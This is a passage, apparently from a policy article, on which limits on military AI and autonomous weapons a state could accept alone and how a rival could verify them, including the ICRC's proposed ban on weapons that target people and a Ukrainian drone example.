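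### Limits a state could accept and still keep up

Some limits would cost a state very little even if its rival ignored them. Others would be reckless for it to accept alone.

| Limit | Could a state keep up? | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides on any nuclear launch | Yes, if its forces can survive a first strike | Hardly at all |
| Officers record who approved each strike | Yes, with a small delay | Only if the state opens its records |
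| No autonomous swarms near a border in peacetime | Yes, if it can move them up quickly | Radar and satellites |
| Machines may attack missiles, drones and vehicles unaided, but not people | Mostly | Wreckage, video and witnesses |
| No training runs above an agreed size | Only if its rivals accept the limit too | Chip guarantees, if they work |
| No targeting software at all | No, against a rival that has it | Almost impossible |

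The fourth limit is close to what the ICRC has sought since 2021. The ICRC wants states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't predict, and to restrict where and for how long armies may use the rest. Ships could still use automatic defences against drones. The distinction between targeting people and targeting equipment isn't clear-cut, because most vehicles have people in them, but the rule would bar armies from sending out machines to hunt individual soldiers.

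A state can also make a limit on use conditional, for example by requiring human approval only while its rival does the same. This makes the promise safer for the state but less reassuring to its rival, since a software update could remove the limit.

A rule that a person must pick every target would be hardest to accept where drones are jammed. A Ukrainian drone that lost contact before its operator had chosen a target would have to turn back or crash. Ukraine would lose some drones and some chances to hit Russian vehicles, and it could estimate how many from its own records before deciding whether to accept the rule.
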